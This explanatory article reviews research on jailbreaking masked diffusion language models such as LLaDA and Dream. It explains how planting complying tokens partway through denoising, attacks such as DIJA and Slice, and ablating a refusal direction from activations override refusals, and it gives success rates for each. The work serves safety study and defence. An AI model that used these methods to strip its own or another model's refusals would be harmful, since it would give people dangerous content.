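# Trajectory-level vulnerabilities in diffusion language models: how refusal can be overridden during generation

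## How masked diffusion language models write text

A masked diffusion language model writes text by filling in blanks. Given a question, it starts with an answer made only of blanks, called mask symbols. It predicts a word for every blank at once, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats this for the remaining blanks. Most chatbots instead use models that write one word at a time, from left to right. Developers build diffusion models mainly for speed, since one pass through the network can produce many words.

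Like other chatbots, these models are usually trained to refuse harmful requests. Several research groups showed in 2025 and 2026 that this refusal can fail partway through an answer. A model that declines almost every harmful request when it starts from blanks will often complete a harmful answer if the half-written text already contains a few complying words. The weakness lies in the trajectory, the sequence of half-written answers between the blank start and the finished text, so anyone who checks only finished answers to ordinary questions will miss it. This section therefore starts with how a model gets from one half-written answer to the next.

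### Left to right, or in any order

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An autoregressive model, the left-to-right kind, computes the probability of a text of $L$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_L$, as a product,

$$P_\theta(w_1 \dots w_L) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} P_\theta(w_j \mid w_{<j}),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the network's trained weights. Generation follows the formula quite literally. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding program picks one and appends it, and the cycle starts again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, traces the resulting slowness to memory: with only one user to serve, the hardware spends far more time moving weights and stored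 context around than computing with them.

Masked diffusion gives up the fixed order. The best-known example is LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. The training consists of damaging text and having the network repair it. For each training text $x_0$, the procedure draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token, independently, with a mask symbol $M$ with probability $t$. The network receives the damaged text $x_t$ and outputs a probability distribution for every masked position. For one damaged text the loss is

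$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log\frac{1}{p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)},$$

and training minimises its average over many texts, values of $t$ and random maskings. The sum covers only the masked positions, so the network earns nothing for copying tokens that are already visible. The factor $1/t$ makes up for the larger number of terms that heavily masked texts contribute. The word "diffusion" comes from image generators, which learn to turn random noise back into pictures; in this kind of text model the masks play the part of the noise.

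Earlier masked language models such as BERT were also trained to predict hidden tokens, but with a fixed share of the tokens hidden. LLaDA can generate text because its training varies that share from almost none to all, which covers every stage between a fully masked sequence and a finished text. Nie and colleagues also point to a proof that the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the training data, so lowering it fits a proper probability model of text. The network is a fairly ordinary Transformer. Its one relevant change is that every position can draw on every other position, including later ones, whereas in an autoregressive model information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

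### One denoising step

To write an answer, the model reverses the masking process. The user or developer first chooses a length $L$ and a number of denoising steps $T$, and the answer starts as $L$ masks placed after the prompt. At each step, the network takes the prompt and the current state of the answer as input and computes a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary for every masked position. The sampler, an ordinary program that surrounds the network, then selects the most probable token at each masked position and uses that token's probability as a confidence score. It commits the few tokens with the highest scores and leaves the other positions masked.

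In symbols, let $q$ be the prompt, $x^{(n)}$ the state of the answer after $n$ steps, and $\mathcal{M}_n$ the set of positions that are still masked. For each position $i$ in $\mathcal{M}_n$ the candidate token and its confidence are

$$\hat{x}^i = \arg\max_{v}\; p_\theta(v \mid q, x^{(n)}), \qquad c^i = p_\theta(\hat{x}^i \mid q, x^{(n)}).$$

The sampler picks a subset $\mathcal{C}_n \subseteq \mathcal{M}_n$, in the usual scheme the $k$ masked positions with the highest $c^i$. With steps counted upwards from zero, the update rule of Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, then reads

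$$x^{(n+1),\,i} = \begin{cases}\hat{x}^i & \text{if } i \in \mathcal{C}_n,\\ x^{(n),\,i} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Most of this subject depends on the second case. A position outside $\mathcal{C}_n$ keeps whatever it held before, a mask or a token, and since $\mathcal{C}_n$ contains only masked positions, a token that enters the answer never leaves it. This is monotonic commitment. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2025) states that in typical implementations the sampler leaves unmasked tokens unchanged and never masks them again. The rule follows from the corruption process used in training, which only turns tokens into masks, so its exact reversal only turns masks into tokens. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends LLaDA to images, likewise describes a reverse step in which revealed tokens stay as they are and each masked token either stays masked or becomes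 a predicted token.

Nie and colleagues explain that the network needs no step number as input because the right prediction depends only on the visible tokens. The input therefore does not record how a token got there, so a token inserted from outside affects later predictions exactly as it would if the sampler had committed it because the network assigned it a high probability. Predictions that the sampler does not commit are discarded. The next step starts from tokens and masks alone, so if a word had a probability of 0.8 at some position and narrowly missed the cut, that probability is not carried over.

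The number of tokens committed per step depends on the settings, and is $k = L/T$ if every step commits the same number. Yamabe and Sakuma use 128 positions and 128 steps, or one token per step. Nie and colleagues ran many of their comparisons with 512 positions and 256 steps, or two tokens per step, and found that accuracy rises as the number of steps approaches the length of the answer, so faster generation is somewhat less accurate. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead commits every masked position whose confidence exceeds a set threshold, so easy passages fill up quickly and hard ones slowly. Its 100-billion-parameter model, which can also edit tokens after committing them, averages 5.9 tokens per pass in its fast mode and 3.6 in its careful mode, and the fast mode scores about one point lower on average across the paper's benchmarks.

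Ranking predictions by confidence is a heuristic. In theory, the sampler should choose which predictions to keep uniformly at random. Nie and colleagues borrowed the confidence rule from image generation because it gave better text. It raised the LLaDA base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.3% to 64.7%. Developers chose the rule to improve the model's output, so any effect it has on refusals is a side effect.

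### Six positions in three steps

Suppose a user asks for a sentence about a cat, the answer has six positions, and the sampler takes three steps, committing two tokens at each. The confidence scores in the table are invented, and an empty square stands for a mask.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| Predictions, step 1 | A (0.48) | cat (0.91) | sleeps (0.34) | on (0.83) | the (0.79) | sofa (0.29) |
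| State after step 1 | □ | cat | □ | on | □ | □ |
| Predictions, step 2 | The (0.88) | | sat (0.52) | | the (0.93) | mat (0.57) |
| State after step 2 | The | cat | □ | on | the | □ |
| Predictions, step 3 | | | sat (0.74) | | | mat (0.81) |
| State after step 3 | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat |

In step 1, "cat" and "on" have the two highest scores, so the sampler commits them in the second and fourth positions, and the sentence grows from the middle. The sampler discards the other four predictions. Three of them later change, "A" to "The", "sleeps" to "sat" and "sofa" to "mat", which is possible because the sampler had not committed them. If it had committed "sofa" in step 1, the sentence would have ended in "sofa", no matter what probability the network later gave "mat".

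In step 3 the sampler fills both remaining positions at once. The network predicted both words from the same state, so its choice of "sat" did not depend on "mat", or vice versa. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* notes that this independence within a step can produce local inconsistencies, such as two words that each fit the sentence but not each other. The last step also has no cut-off, so every position still masked gets a token, even if the network's best guess is poor.

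### Two meanings of "remasking"

The literature uses the word "remask" for two different operations. In the denoising step that Nie and colleagues describe, the model fills in all the masked positions, and the sampler then "remasks" the predictions with the lowest confidence, turning them back into masks. Their "low-confidence remasking" is the same procedure as committing the predictions with the highest confidence. In the cat example, step 1 remasks four predictions in this sense. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a study of the safety of these models, also uses the word for returning unselected predictions to masks.

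In its other sense, remasking means erasing a token that the sampler committed in an earlier step, so that the model can predict that position again. The standard sampler never does this. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training methods, notes that LLaDA's two original strategies, random and confidence-based, give masking scores only to positions that were masked before the step began. A standard masked diffusion model therefore does not go back over its draft and correct it, although the terms "iterative refinement" and "remasking" may suggest that it does. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes a word that has replaced a mask as locked in, even if the surrounding context later changes. Some newer samplers and safety measures do erase or edit committed tokens, so the two senses of remasking need to be kept separate.

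### Writing in blocks

The answer's length is set in advance, so the model marks the end of a shorter answer with an end token, an ordinary item in its vocabulary. The program cuts the answer at the first end token, as *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes for LLaDA.

This device works poorly with the confidence rule. When Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA on questions and answers, they padded short answers with end tokens, so the training data contained a great many of them. As a result, a sampler that ranks the whole answer by confidence commits far too many end tokens. On GSM8K, the instruction-trained LLaDA scores 72.0% when the sampler chooses positions at random and 12.9% when it chooses by confidence.

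Their remedy is to divide the answer into blocks and write the blocks from left to right. Within a block, the sampler works as before, filling in tokens in any order. When the block has no masks left, the sampler moves to the next one, with the prompt and all finished blocks as context. With blocks of 32 tokens and the confidence rule inside each block, the score rises to 73.8%. The base model, which had no such padding in its training, hardly changes (64.7% without blocks, 64.4% with them). Papers call this method "semi-autoregressive", which is a fair description because a block length of one token gives plain left-to-right writing and a block as long as the answer gives unrestricted diffusion.

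Settings used in practice fall all along that range. LLaDA's own benchmark results used blocks of 8 tokens in a 256-token answer for GSM8K, and a single 512-token block for a set of science questions. Block length complicates any statement about what happens "early". When a model writes a 128-token answer in blocks of 32 at one token per step, the first 32 steps can commit tokens only in the first 32 positions. Early steps and early positions then largely coincide, so an experimenter has to place tokens by hand or drop the blocks to tell their effects apart.

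### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues text and will usually continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers turn it into an instruct model by fine-tuning it on pairs of prompts and good answers, and many then add reinforcement learning that rewards preferred answers. LLaDA's developers fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs, masking tokens only in the answers, and did not use reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues report no separate safety stage, so LLaDA's refusals presumably come from examples among those pairs.

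A refusal is an answer that declines to help with a request, and models phrase refusals with little variation. Wang and colleagues gave the instruct version of LLaDA the harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test collection, and 97.4% of its safe answers followed the pattern of an apology and then a statement that it cannot assist. This fixed wording lets researchers follow a word such as "sorry" through the denoising steps. It also partly explains why safety in autoregressive models tends to depend on the first few tokens of the answer, a tendency known as shallow alignment.

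The extra training greatly reduces unsafe answers when nobody interferes with generation. On the same collection, the LLaDA base model gave an unsafe answer to 86.3% of the requests and the instruct model to 1.3%. For Dream, another diffusion model, the figures were 66.5% and 1.9%.

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Li and colleagues distinguish malicious queries, which ask for something harmful in plain words, from jailbreak queries, which disguise the same intent to get past the safety training. Both kinds work through the prompt. An attacker can also tamper with a diffusion model's answer directly, because the answer exists from the start as a row of positions, and someone who controls the software around the model can put tokens into that row before or during generation. This requires much more access than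 typing a question, so a success rate means little unless it is reported with what the attacker could access.

Researchers collect far too many answers to read them all, so they rely on automatic judges. The crudest is keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains a typical refusal phrase. Next come guard models such as Llama Guard, which are classifiers trained to sort text into safe and unsafe, and then general-purpose models such as GPT-4o that receive instructions for grading. Yamabe and Sakuma use all three, and Wang and colleagues use Llama Guard 3. Given $N$ test requests with answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the attack success rate is

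$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{Judge}(y_j) = \text{harmful}],$$

the share of answers that the judge calls harmful; the symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. JailbreakBench, which several of the studies use, has 100 requests, so one answer moves the rate by a full percentage point, and differences of two or three points mean little.

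The choice of judge matters more for diffusion models than one might expect. Wang and colleagues show an answer from a safety-trained model that begins with an apology but later gives harmful instructions, which can happen when different parts of a text take shape at different times. Keyword matching would count this answer as safe. The term "attack success rate" can also mislead, because researchers report it even for runs without any attack, where it measures how often the model complies when asked directly.

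### Which models the research covers, and which ones people use

Four models recur in the safety studies. LLaDA is the most common, usually in its 8-billion-parameter instruct version, and LLaDA 1.5 is its successor. Dream has 7 billion parameters and, like LLaDA, comes in base and instruct versions. MMaDA handles images as well as text and appears in a version named MixCoT. Yamabe and Sakuma tested three of these models on JailbreakBench without any attack, using GPT-4o as the judge, and found success rates of 2.0% for LLaDA Instruct, 1.0% for LLaDA 1.5 and 79.7% for MMaDA MixCoT. They label MMaDA unaligned, and its high rate supports that label. Because MMaDA has little refusal to override, results on it are more useful for judging whether a defence can install refusals than for understanding how an attack removes them.

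None of the four is a leading product in late 2026. The clearest case of commercial use is Mercury, from the American company Inception. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, published on 19 October 2026, announced Mercury 3, which is available through the company's own interface and resellers such as OpenRouter and Vercel. The company says the model generates 1,068 tokens per second and is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. Earlier in the year, Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reported that dozens of enterprises had put the previous model, Mercury 2, into production and that it was serving search, voice and coding products. Mercury 2 is also in the model catalogue of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where Microsoft's *Mercury-2* page describes its method as "parallel refinement rather than sequential decoding". That description fits both models that lock their tokens in and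 models that revise them. The Mercury 3 announcement does not make clear which kind Mercury is, and without the commitment rule nobody outside the company can tell how far findings on LLaDA apply to it.

Other developers have released downloadable weights, though this doesn't show how many people rely on the models. China's Ant Group published LLaDA2.1 in February 2026 in sizes of 16 and 100 billion parameters. It keeps the mask-based scheme but can also edit committed tokens. NVIDIA's models, described in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026), have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and can also write from left to right. Google released DiffusionGemma as an experimental model on 10 June 2026. It starts from random tokens instead of masks and can revise any position in the block it is working on, so the update rule above does not describe it. In Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue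 and Flennerhag (2026) recommend the autoregressive Gemma 4 to anyone who needs the best quality.

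## When refusal appears during denoising

Researchers can watch a refusal form without changing the answer by recording the network's predictions at each denoising step, including those the sampler discards. In LLaDA and Dream, refusals form early. Wang and colleagues used "sorry" and "can't" as markers of refusal and found the step and position at which each was most often the network's top prediction. Both words clustered in the first 8% of denoising steps and at positions 2% to 8% of the way into the answer. For a 128-token answer written one token per step, that is about the first ten steps and the third to tenth positions.

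The finding about positions is expected, since refusals usually open with "I'm sorry", which puts "sorry" at about the third token. The timing is more informative, because a sampler that ranks by confidence could also start in the middle of the answer, as it did in the cat example. *GPO-V* (2026), a study of diffusion models that take images as well as text, describes immediate refusal as the most common pattern but also reports refusals that build up gradually over later steps.

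### Building a list of refusal words

Two words give a narrow view, so Wang and colleagues built a longer list for each model. They ran the instruct model and its base model through the same denoising process on the harmful requests from StrongREJECT and compared the two sets of predictions. In the notation used above, with $p^i$ for the distribution at position $i$, they computed

$$\Delta_n^i(v) = p^i_{\text{instruct}}(v \mid q, x^{(n)}) - p^i_{\text{base}}(v \mid q, x^{(n)}),$$

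which is the amount by which the extra training raises the probability of token $v$ at that position and step. They averaged this difference over all the requests, the first 8 steps and the first 8 positions, and kept the tokens with the highest scores. Then they measured the same candidates on HumanEval, a set of harmless programming tasks, and dropped any token that was also fairly probable there.

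The ten strongest entries for LLaDA are "sorry", "cannot", "unable", the "'t" of "can't", "but", "assist", "information", "illegal", "dangerous" and "provide". Dream's list includes "refuse" and "harmful", but also "really" and "important". Some of these words don't clearly signal refusal. "But" presumably comes from "I'm sorry, but", and an answer that complies with a request for dangerous advice could easily contain "information" or "provide". The harmless tasks would not have filtered out such words well, because answers to programming tasks are largely code.

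### Signal, commitment and persistence

With the list in hand, Wang and colleagues followed the first 16 positions of each answer and measured three things. A refusal signal is present when a word from the list is the top prediction at one of these positions, whether or not the sampler keeps it. Commitment means that the sampler does keep it. Persistence measures how long the refusal stays in contention. For this they added up the probabilities of all the words on the list,

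$$m^i(n) = \sum_{v \in R} p^i_{\text{instruct}}(v \mid q, x^{(n)}),$$

where $R$ is the list, and counted the longest unbroken run of steps, before the position received a token, in which the sum stayed above a threshold. They took the threshold from the harmless tasks, at the 95th percentile of the values found there: 0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream. These are low bars. A refusal can count as active with well under 1% of the probability, so persistence shows that refusal has not died out at a position, and says little about whether it is ahead.

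| Runs | Signal appeared | Refusal word committed | Mean persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe answer | 98% | 4.1% | 7.41 steps |
| LLaDA, safe answer | 100% | 98% | 21.28 steps |
| Dream, unsafe answer | 96% | 2% | 4.86 steps |
| Dream, safe answer | 100% | 100% | 18.77 steps |

In nearly every run that ended in an unsafe answer, a word from the refusal list was at some point the network's best guess for one of the opening positions, but the sampler almost never kept it. Wang and colleagues describe such signals as "overwritten", which is a little misleading, since the sampler never committed them. Discarded predictions leave no trace, so if a refusal word is the best guess at step 3, the network has to predict it again at step 4, given whatever tokens the sampler has committed in the meantime. Refusal words had much higher probability in safe runs than in unsafe ones throughout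 the early and middle steps, averaged over the positions that were still masked.

The commitment column is probably the least informative part of the table, because LLaDA's stock apology means that a safe run commits a refusal word almost by definition. The signal column is more informative because it rules out the simplest explanation of an unsafe answer, that refusal never came up. But the test is lenient, because one hit at any of 16 positions, at any step, is enough, and the word list includes "but". Wang and colleagues do not report how often the same signal appears on harmless requests, which would show how much of the 98% is accidental.

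The persistence count stops when the position receives a token, so a run in which the sampler quickly fills the opening with complying words gets a low count, however strong the refusal was before. The safe and unsafe runs probably also come from different kinds of prompts. LLaDA rarely gives unsafe answers to plain requests, but it did so 8% to 9% of the time when the researchers applied DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models. Most of the unsafe runs therefore probably involve an attack, which may weaken the refusal signal from the start.

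Even so, bookkeeping alone is unlikely to explain a threefold gap for LLaDA and a nearly fourfold one for Dream. A quirk of one training run is also unlikely, because the same pattern appears in both models and LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, while Dream's started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model. Only experiments that fix tokens can show whether committing a refusal word causes the safe answer or merely accompanies it.

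### Competition within a single step

A refusal word can have a high probability and still not be selected, because of how the sampler chooses among positions. In an autoregressive model, "sorry" and "here" compete for the next position. In a diffusion model, both can be top predictions at the same time, each at its own position, so the selection depends on how the sampler ranks those positions.

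Li and colleagues looked for this conflict in LLaDA. They gave it harmless requests, openly harmful ones from the AdvBench collection, and disguised harmful ones from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts modelled on those that real users write. For each request, they recorded the predictions at the first 8 positions during the first 3 steps, both at the output and at layer 27, which is near the output. For harmless and openly harmful requests, the predictions favoured a single response, either help or refusal. For disguised requests, layer 27 gave high probability to "sorry" at some positions and to "Here" at others. By the output layer, where each position has taken in more information from the rest, the predictions favoured one response more clearly. The recordings cover only five examples from each collection, so they illustrate a mechanism but cannot show how common it is.

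Suppose the network predicts "Here" for the first position with probability 0.65 and "sorry" for the third with probability 0.60, and the sampler commits one token per step. It commits "Here" and turns "sorry" back into a mask. At the next step, the probability of "sorry" drops because an apology makes little sense in an answer that begins with "Here". If the two probabilities had been swapped, the network would probably have refused, even though they differ by only 0.05. Li and colleagues argue that this greedy rule, which always takes the highest score, prunes safe continuations too soon.

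### Choosing positions at random

Li and colleagues tested the argument by replacing the confidence ranking with random selection. Their control keeps the network's predictions but chooses which masked positions to commit at random, so a slightly less confident "sorry" is as likely to be committed as a more confident "Here". On WildJailbreak, this lowered LLaDA's attack success rate from 23.95% to 20.65%. The paper's introduction reports an improvement of about 10.3% there, which matches neither the drop of 3.3 percentage points nor the relative drop of about 14%.

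The effect varied with the attack. Against AutoDAN, which uses a search algorithm to write jailbreak prompts, the rate for LLaDA fell from 39.23% to 29.62%. Against DIJA and PAD, which need access to the row of tokens and place text among the masks, it fell only from 98.65% to 95.96% and from 93.65% to 88.65%. This makes sense because the order in which the sampler fills the remaining masks can do little to counter text already in place. Dream had less room to improve on WildJailbreak, where its rate fell from 3.30% to 2.30%, but its rate under DIJA fell by 20 points, to 79.23%.

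Random selection also makes the text worse. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 74.68% to 63.91%, and Dream's from 77.48% to 70.58%. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, rose with the degree of randomness in all four models Li and colleagues tested. A milder version, in which random noise makes up 30% of each position's score, brought LLaDA to 21.00% on WildJailbreak and 67.55% on GSM8K. This version kept most of the safety gain with about two thirds of the accuracy loss, and the DiffuGuard defence builds on this kind of compromise.

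The control may lower attack success only because random selection makes the model worse at everything, including harmful answers. The attack success rate against LLaDA on WildJailbreak and the model's accuracy on school mathematics both fell by about a seventh. The automatic judge is also instructed to count filler and irrelevant text as safe, so a garbled harmful answer would lower the attack success rate without any refusal. AutoDAN's success rate fell by a quarter, which is harder to explain this way. To tell whether the model refused more often or just answered worse, one would have to count how many of the newly safe answers are refusals, and Li and colleagues do not report that count for the control.

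### A refusal direction inside the network

Researchers can also look for refusal in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token before it predicts a word. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) compared the average activations for harmful prompts that the model refuses with those for harmless prompts, and treated the difference as a "refusal direction". They then removed the component along this direction from the activations while the model wrote its answer. This requires full control of the model's internals, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

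Removing this one direction eliminated most of LLaDA's refusals. On JailbreakBench, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 97% to 0%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 99% to 16%. For LLaDA 1.5, the share rated safe fell from 100% to 19%. Removing a direction derived from English prompts also lowered the share rated safe on Chinese prompts, from 99% to 31%, so the direction is not specific to the English word "sorry".

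The timing agrees with the word counts. Shnaidman and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaDA but removed the direction only during certain steps. Removing it during the first steps of each block sharply reduced safety, while removing it during the last steps had little effect until the window was long enough to include early steps. Removing it in the first block alone reduced safety nearly as much as removing it in every block. This is stronger evidence than a record of predictions, because they changed the generation process and saw the outcome change.

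Removing the direction from the prompt's tokens produced most of the effect, while removing it from the answer's tokens alone changed very little. The refusal seems to start in how the network represents the request and then to appear in the first tokens of the answer. That would explain why refusal words can appear at the first steps, when the answer is all masks and the network has only the prompt to work from.

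One measurement appears to contradict this account. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, tracked how closely LLaDA's activations in the first block align with a direction that separates harmful from harmless inputs. The alignment was weak in the early steps and grew stronger through the middle and late ones, whereas refusal words appear early. The two measurements most likely track different things. Lee and colleagues scored the answer's tokens, which can hardly carry much harmful meaning until words have been filled in. If so, a monitor that relies on harmful content will detect little during the steps in which the refusal succeeds or fails.

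Lee and colleagues also tracked tokens that scored as risky when the sampler committed them. After 32 steps, 80% of these positions still scored as risky in successful jailbreaks, compared with 64% in failed ones. A position's score can fall even though its token stays fixed, because the network recomputes every activation at each step as the surrounding text fills in. The modest difference suggests that risky tokens alone do not determine whether a jailbreak succeeds.

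### Are refusal words a good proxy for safety?

Most of this evidence uses refusal words as a proxy for safe behaviour. That is reasonable for LLaDA on plain requests, because its refusals are so uniform, but it is less reliable under attack. When Wang and colleagues applied DIJA to the StrongREJECT requests, 84.66% of LLaDA's safe answers still used the usual apology, so a search for the stock phrase could miss about one safe answer in seven.

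An answer without refusal phrases may still be harmless. Shnaidman and colleagues compared their steering method with Slice, an existing attack that plants a complying opening in the answer. Both methods reduced the share of LLaDA's answers with a refusal phrase to 0%, but Llama Guard 2 rated 57% of the answers safe after Slice and 16% after steering. Counting only refusal phrases would miss this difference. In one of the printed examples for LLaDA 1.5, the answer breaks off after a few words, before it reaches anything harmful. Counting refusal phrases also misclassifies answers that apologise and then comply, like the one described in the previous section, as refusals.

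Judges that read the whole answer avoid these mistakes, but they disagree with one another. For the same LLaDA answers to WildJailbreak, Li and colleagues obtained an attack success rate of 7.75% with Llama Guard 3 and 23.95% with GPT-4o-mini, a gap about five times as large as the effect of random selection. Human graders read 200 of the answers and arrived at 22.50%, but they decided only whether the model had attempted to refuse. Because their labels use refusal as a proxy for harm, their agreement with GPT-4o-mini doesn't show that it judges harm more accurately. Wang and colleagues asked their two graders to look for harmful content anywhere in the answer, including after an apology. On JailbreakBench requests under DIJA, the graders rated 12% and 14% of LLaDA's answers unsafe, compared with 8% for Llama Guard 3. If Llama Guard 3 also classified the runs in the table above, a few of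 those labeled safe may have been unsafe.

Another option is to use the network's activations instead of words. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple classifier on activations to tell harmful from harmless prompts, and applied it at each denoising step. Averaging the activations over all the steps usually worked slightly better than using those of the last step alone. On a scale from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms, averaging raised the score from 86.6 to 87.6 for LLaDA Instruct and from 76.1 to 79.4 for the newer LLaDA 2.0 mini, but lowered it from 87.9 to 87.4 for LLaDA 1.5. So the intermediate steps hold some information that is missing at the end, but not much.

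Liu and colleagues also found steps at which the classifier's score was nearly undecided, which they call hesitation steps. These steps tend to be consecutive, and they are more common for prompts written to evade safety measures. Such prompts made up 47% of the test collection but between 67% and 89% of the cases with the most hesitation steps. Hesitation steps resemble the short-lived refusals that Wang and colleagues counted and the mixed predictions that Li and colleagues recorded. The resemblance may be partly superficial, because the classifier was trained on labels for the prompts. An undecided score could mean that the network is close to both refusing and complying, or only that the request is hard to classify. Liu and colleagues did not check the scores against the text the models then generated.

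## How tokens fixed early steer the rest of the answer

In 2025 and 2026, several teams fixed tokens by hand, mostly in LLaDA, let the model fill in the rest, and compared the answers. They found that a few tokens fixed while most of the answer is still blank can largely determine whether the finished answer is harmful. Li and colleagues call this denoising-path dependence. Once the sampler commits a token, every later prediction has to fit around it.

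Timing, position and the number of fixed tokens are easy to confuse, and the main experiments vary different ones:

| What the researchers fixed | How many tokens | Where in the answer | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a harmful answer | 1 to 32 | scattered at random | later steps mean more tokens |
| A complying or refusing phrase | one short phrase | from the start to three quarters of the way through | before the first step |
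| A refusal word the model already favours | one | wherever the model ranks it first | steps 1 to 64 |
| The word "Sorry" | one | first position | steps 1 to 32 of 64 |

### Planting parts of a harmful answer

Yamabe and Sakuma used the name "priming vulnerability" for the tendency of an aligned model to complete a harmful answer once complying tokens appear in an intermediate state. To measure it, they had another model write a harmful answer to each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, and human annotators reviewed the answers. At a chosen step, the researchers replaced the target model's predictions with the prepared answer, and the sampler turned most of it back into masks. With 128 positions and 128 steps, intervening at step 1 left one token of the harmful answer in place, intervening at step 4 left four, and so on. The model then filled in the remaining positions as usual.

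The table gives the attack success rates in per cent, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | No attack | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 16 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct | 2.0 | 17.3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 88.7 | 96.7 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 35.0 | 62.0 | 87.3 | 96.7 |
| MMaDA MixCoT | 79.7 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 |

Yamabe and Sakuma give 21% for LLaDA at step 1 in their text, but the mean of three runs is 17.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the 21% may well come from a single run. With either figure, one token out of 128 makes a harmful answer roughly eight to ten times as common.

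The table shows the rates rising with the number of planted tokens. It can't show that the model becomes more vulnerable as generation goes on, because the step number is also the number of planted tokens. The intervention discards whatever the model had committed before it, so the state at step 32 holds 32 tokens of the harmful answer and none of the model's own. LLaDA's network receives no step number, so it would make the same predictions if someone had planted those tokens before generation began.

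In terms of odds, the first token has by far the largest effect. It multiplies LLaDA's odds of a harmful answer by about ten, from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 5, while each of the next 31 tokens multiplies them by about 1.17 on average. These factors are rough, because two harmful answers in 100 are too few to fix the starting odds precisely. Refusal is also presumably much easier to override on some requests than on others, which would flatten the curve too. On 50 requests from AdvBench, one token raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers only from 2% to 8%, a difference of three answers, whereas four tokens raised it to 54%. The effect of a handful of tokens is therefore well established, but the size of the effect of exactly one is less certain.

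The judges' results also diverge more as more tokens are planted. With 32 planted tokens, GPT-4o rated 96.7% of LLaDA's answers harmful and Llama Guard 3 rated 92.0% harmful, but only 72.7% were free of refusal phrases. So at least 24% of the answers contained a listed phrase and were still rated harmful by GPT-4o. Some of these are probably apologies followed by compliance. Others may be false matches, since the list includes everyday words such as "However". The planted tokens, which LLaDA did not write, also make up a quarter of each answer, and the judge's rating covers them too.

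Other ways of exploiting the weakness also reach high success rates, though the numbers vary widely between teams. Yamabe and Sakuma measured 92.0% for DIJA against LLaDA, or 83.0% with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Wang and colleagues obtained only 8% with the same judge and requests. The two teams presumably set up the attack differently, and the gap is large enough that rates are better compared within a study than across studies. An attacker who can compute with the model's weights can also succeed by changing only the prompt, which raised LLaDA's rate from 2.0% to 58.0% in Yamabe and Sakuma's tests.

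### The same phrase in different places

To isolate the effect of position, Wang and colleagues kept the wording and timing constant. Before the first denoising step, they placed a short phrase at one of five points in a blank answer of 128 tokens and let the model write around it. The phrase was either an agreement to help that introduced instructions or a refusal. They took the requests from StrongREJECT and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for the four combinations in which the phrase goes against the model's usual behaviour.

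| Model and phrase | No phrase | Start | 12.5% in | 25% in | 50% in | 75% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct, complying | 1.29 | 93.93 | 71.88 | 51.12 | 38.34 | 29.71 |
| Dream Instruct, complying | 1.92 | 74.12 | 31.63 | 20.45 | 5.11 | 5.11 |
| LLaDA base, refusing | 86.26 | 7.67 | 16.61 | 35.14 | 35.46 | 41.85 |
| Dream base, refusing | 66.45 | 10.86 | 24.60 | 35.78 | 48.56 | 60.38 |

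Wang and colleagues conclude that tokens committed early affect safety wherever they stand in the answer, and that leading positions amplify the effect. This is clearly right for LLaDA, where a complying phrase makes unsafe answers more than twenty times as common even when it is placed three quarters of the way through. The conclusion is overstated for Dream, because a complying phrase in the second half raises the rate of unsafe answers by only about three points, and a refusing phrase at the last position lowers it by only six. Dream was adapted from an autoregressive model, and the difference may arise because its network still relies more on what comes before a word than on what comes after it, but the experiment does not test this.

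Some of the decline with position probably has a simpler cause. A phrase planted three quarters of the way through the answer leaves fewer than 32 positions for the instructions it introduces. It also leaves the opening free, where these models normally put an apology. This is why the answer described earlier began with an apology and then gave harmful instructions, starting at the planted phrase.

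The results for the base models are perhaps the most informative. These models have had no safety training, so when they continue a refusal that someone else began, they do so because they learned to make text consistent. The same skill seems to make the instruct models continue a planted agreement. If so, the priming vulnerability is not a separate defect that a developer could find and remove.

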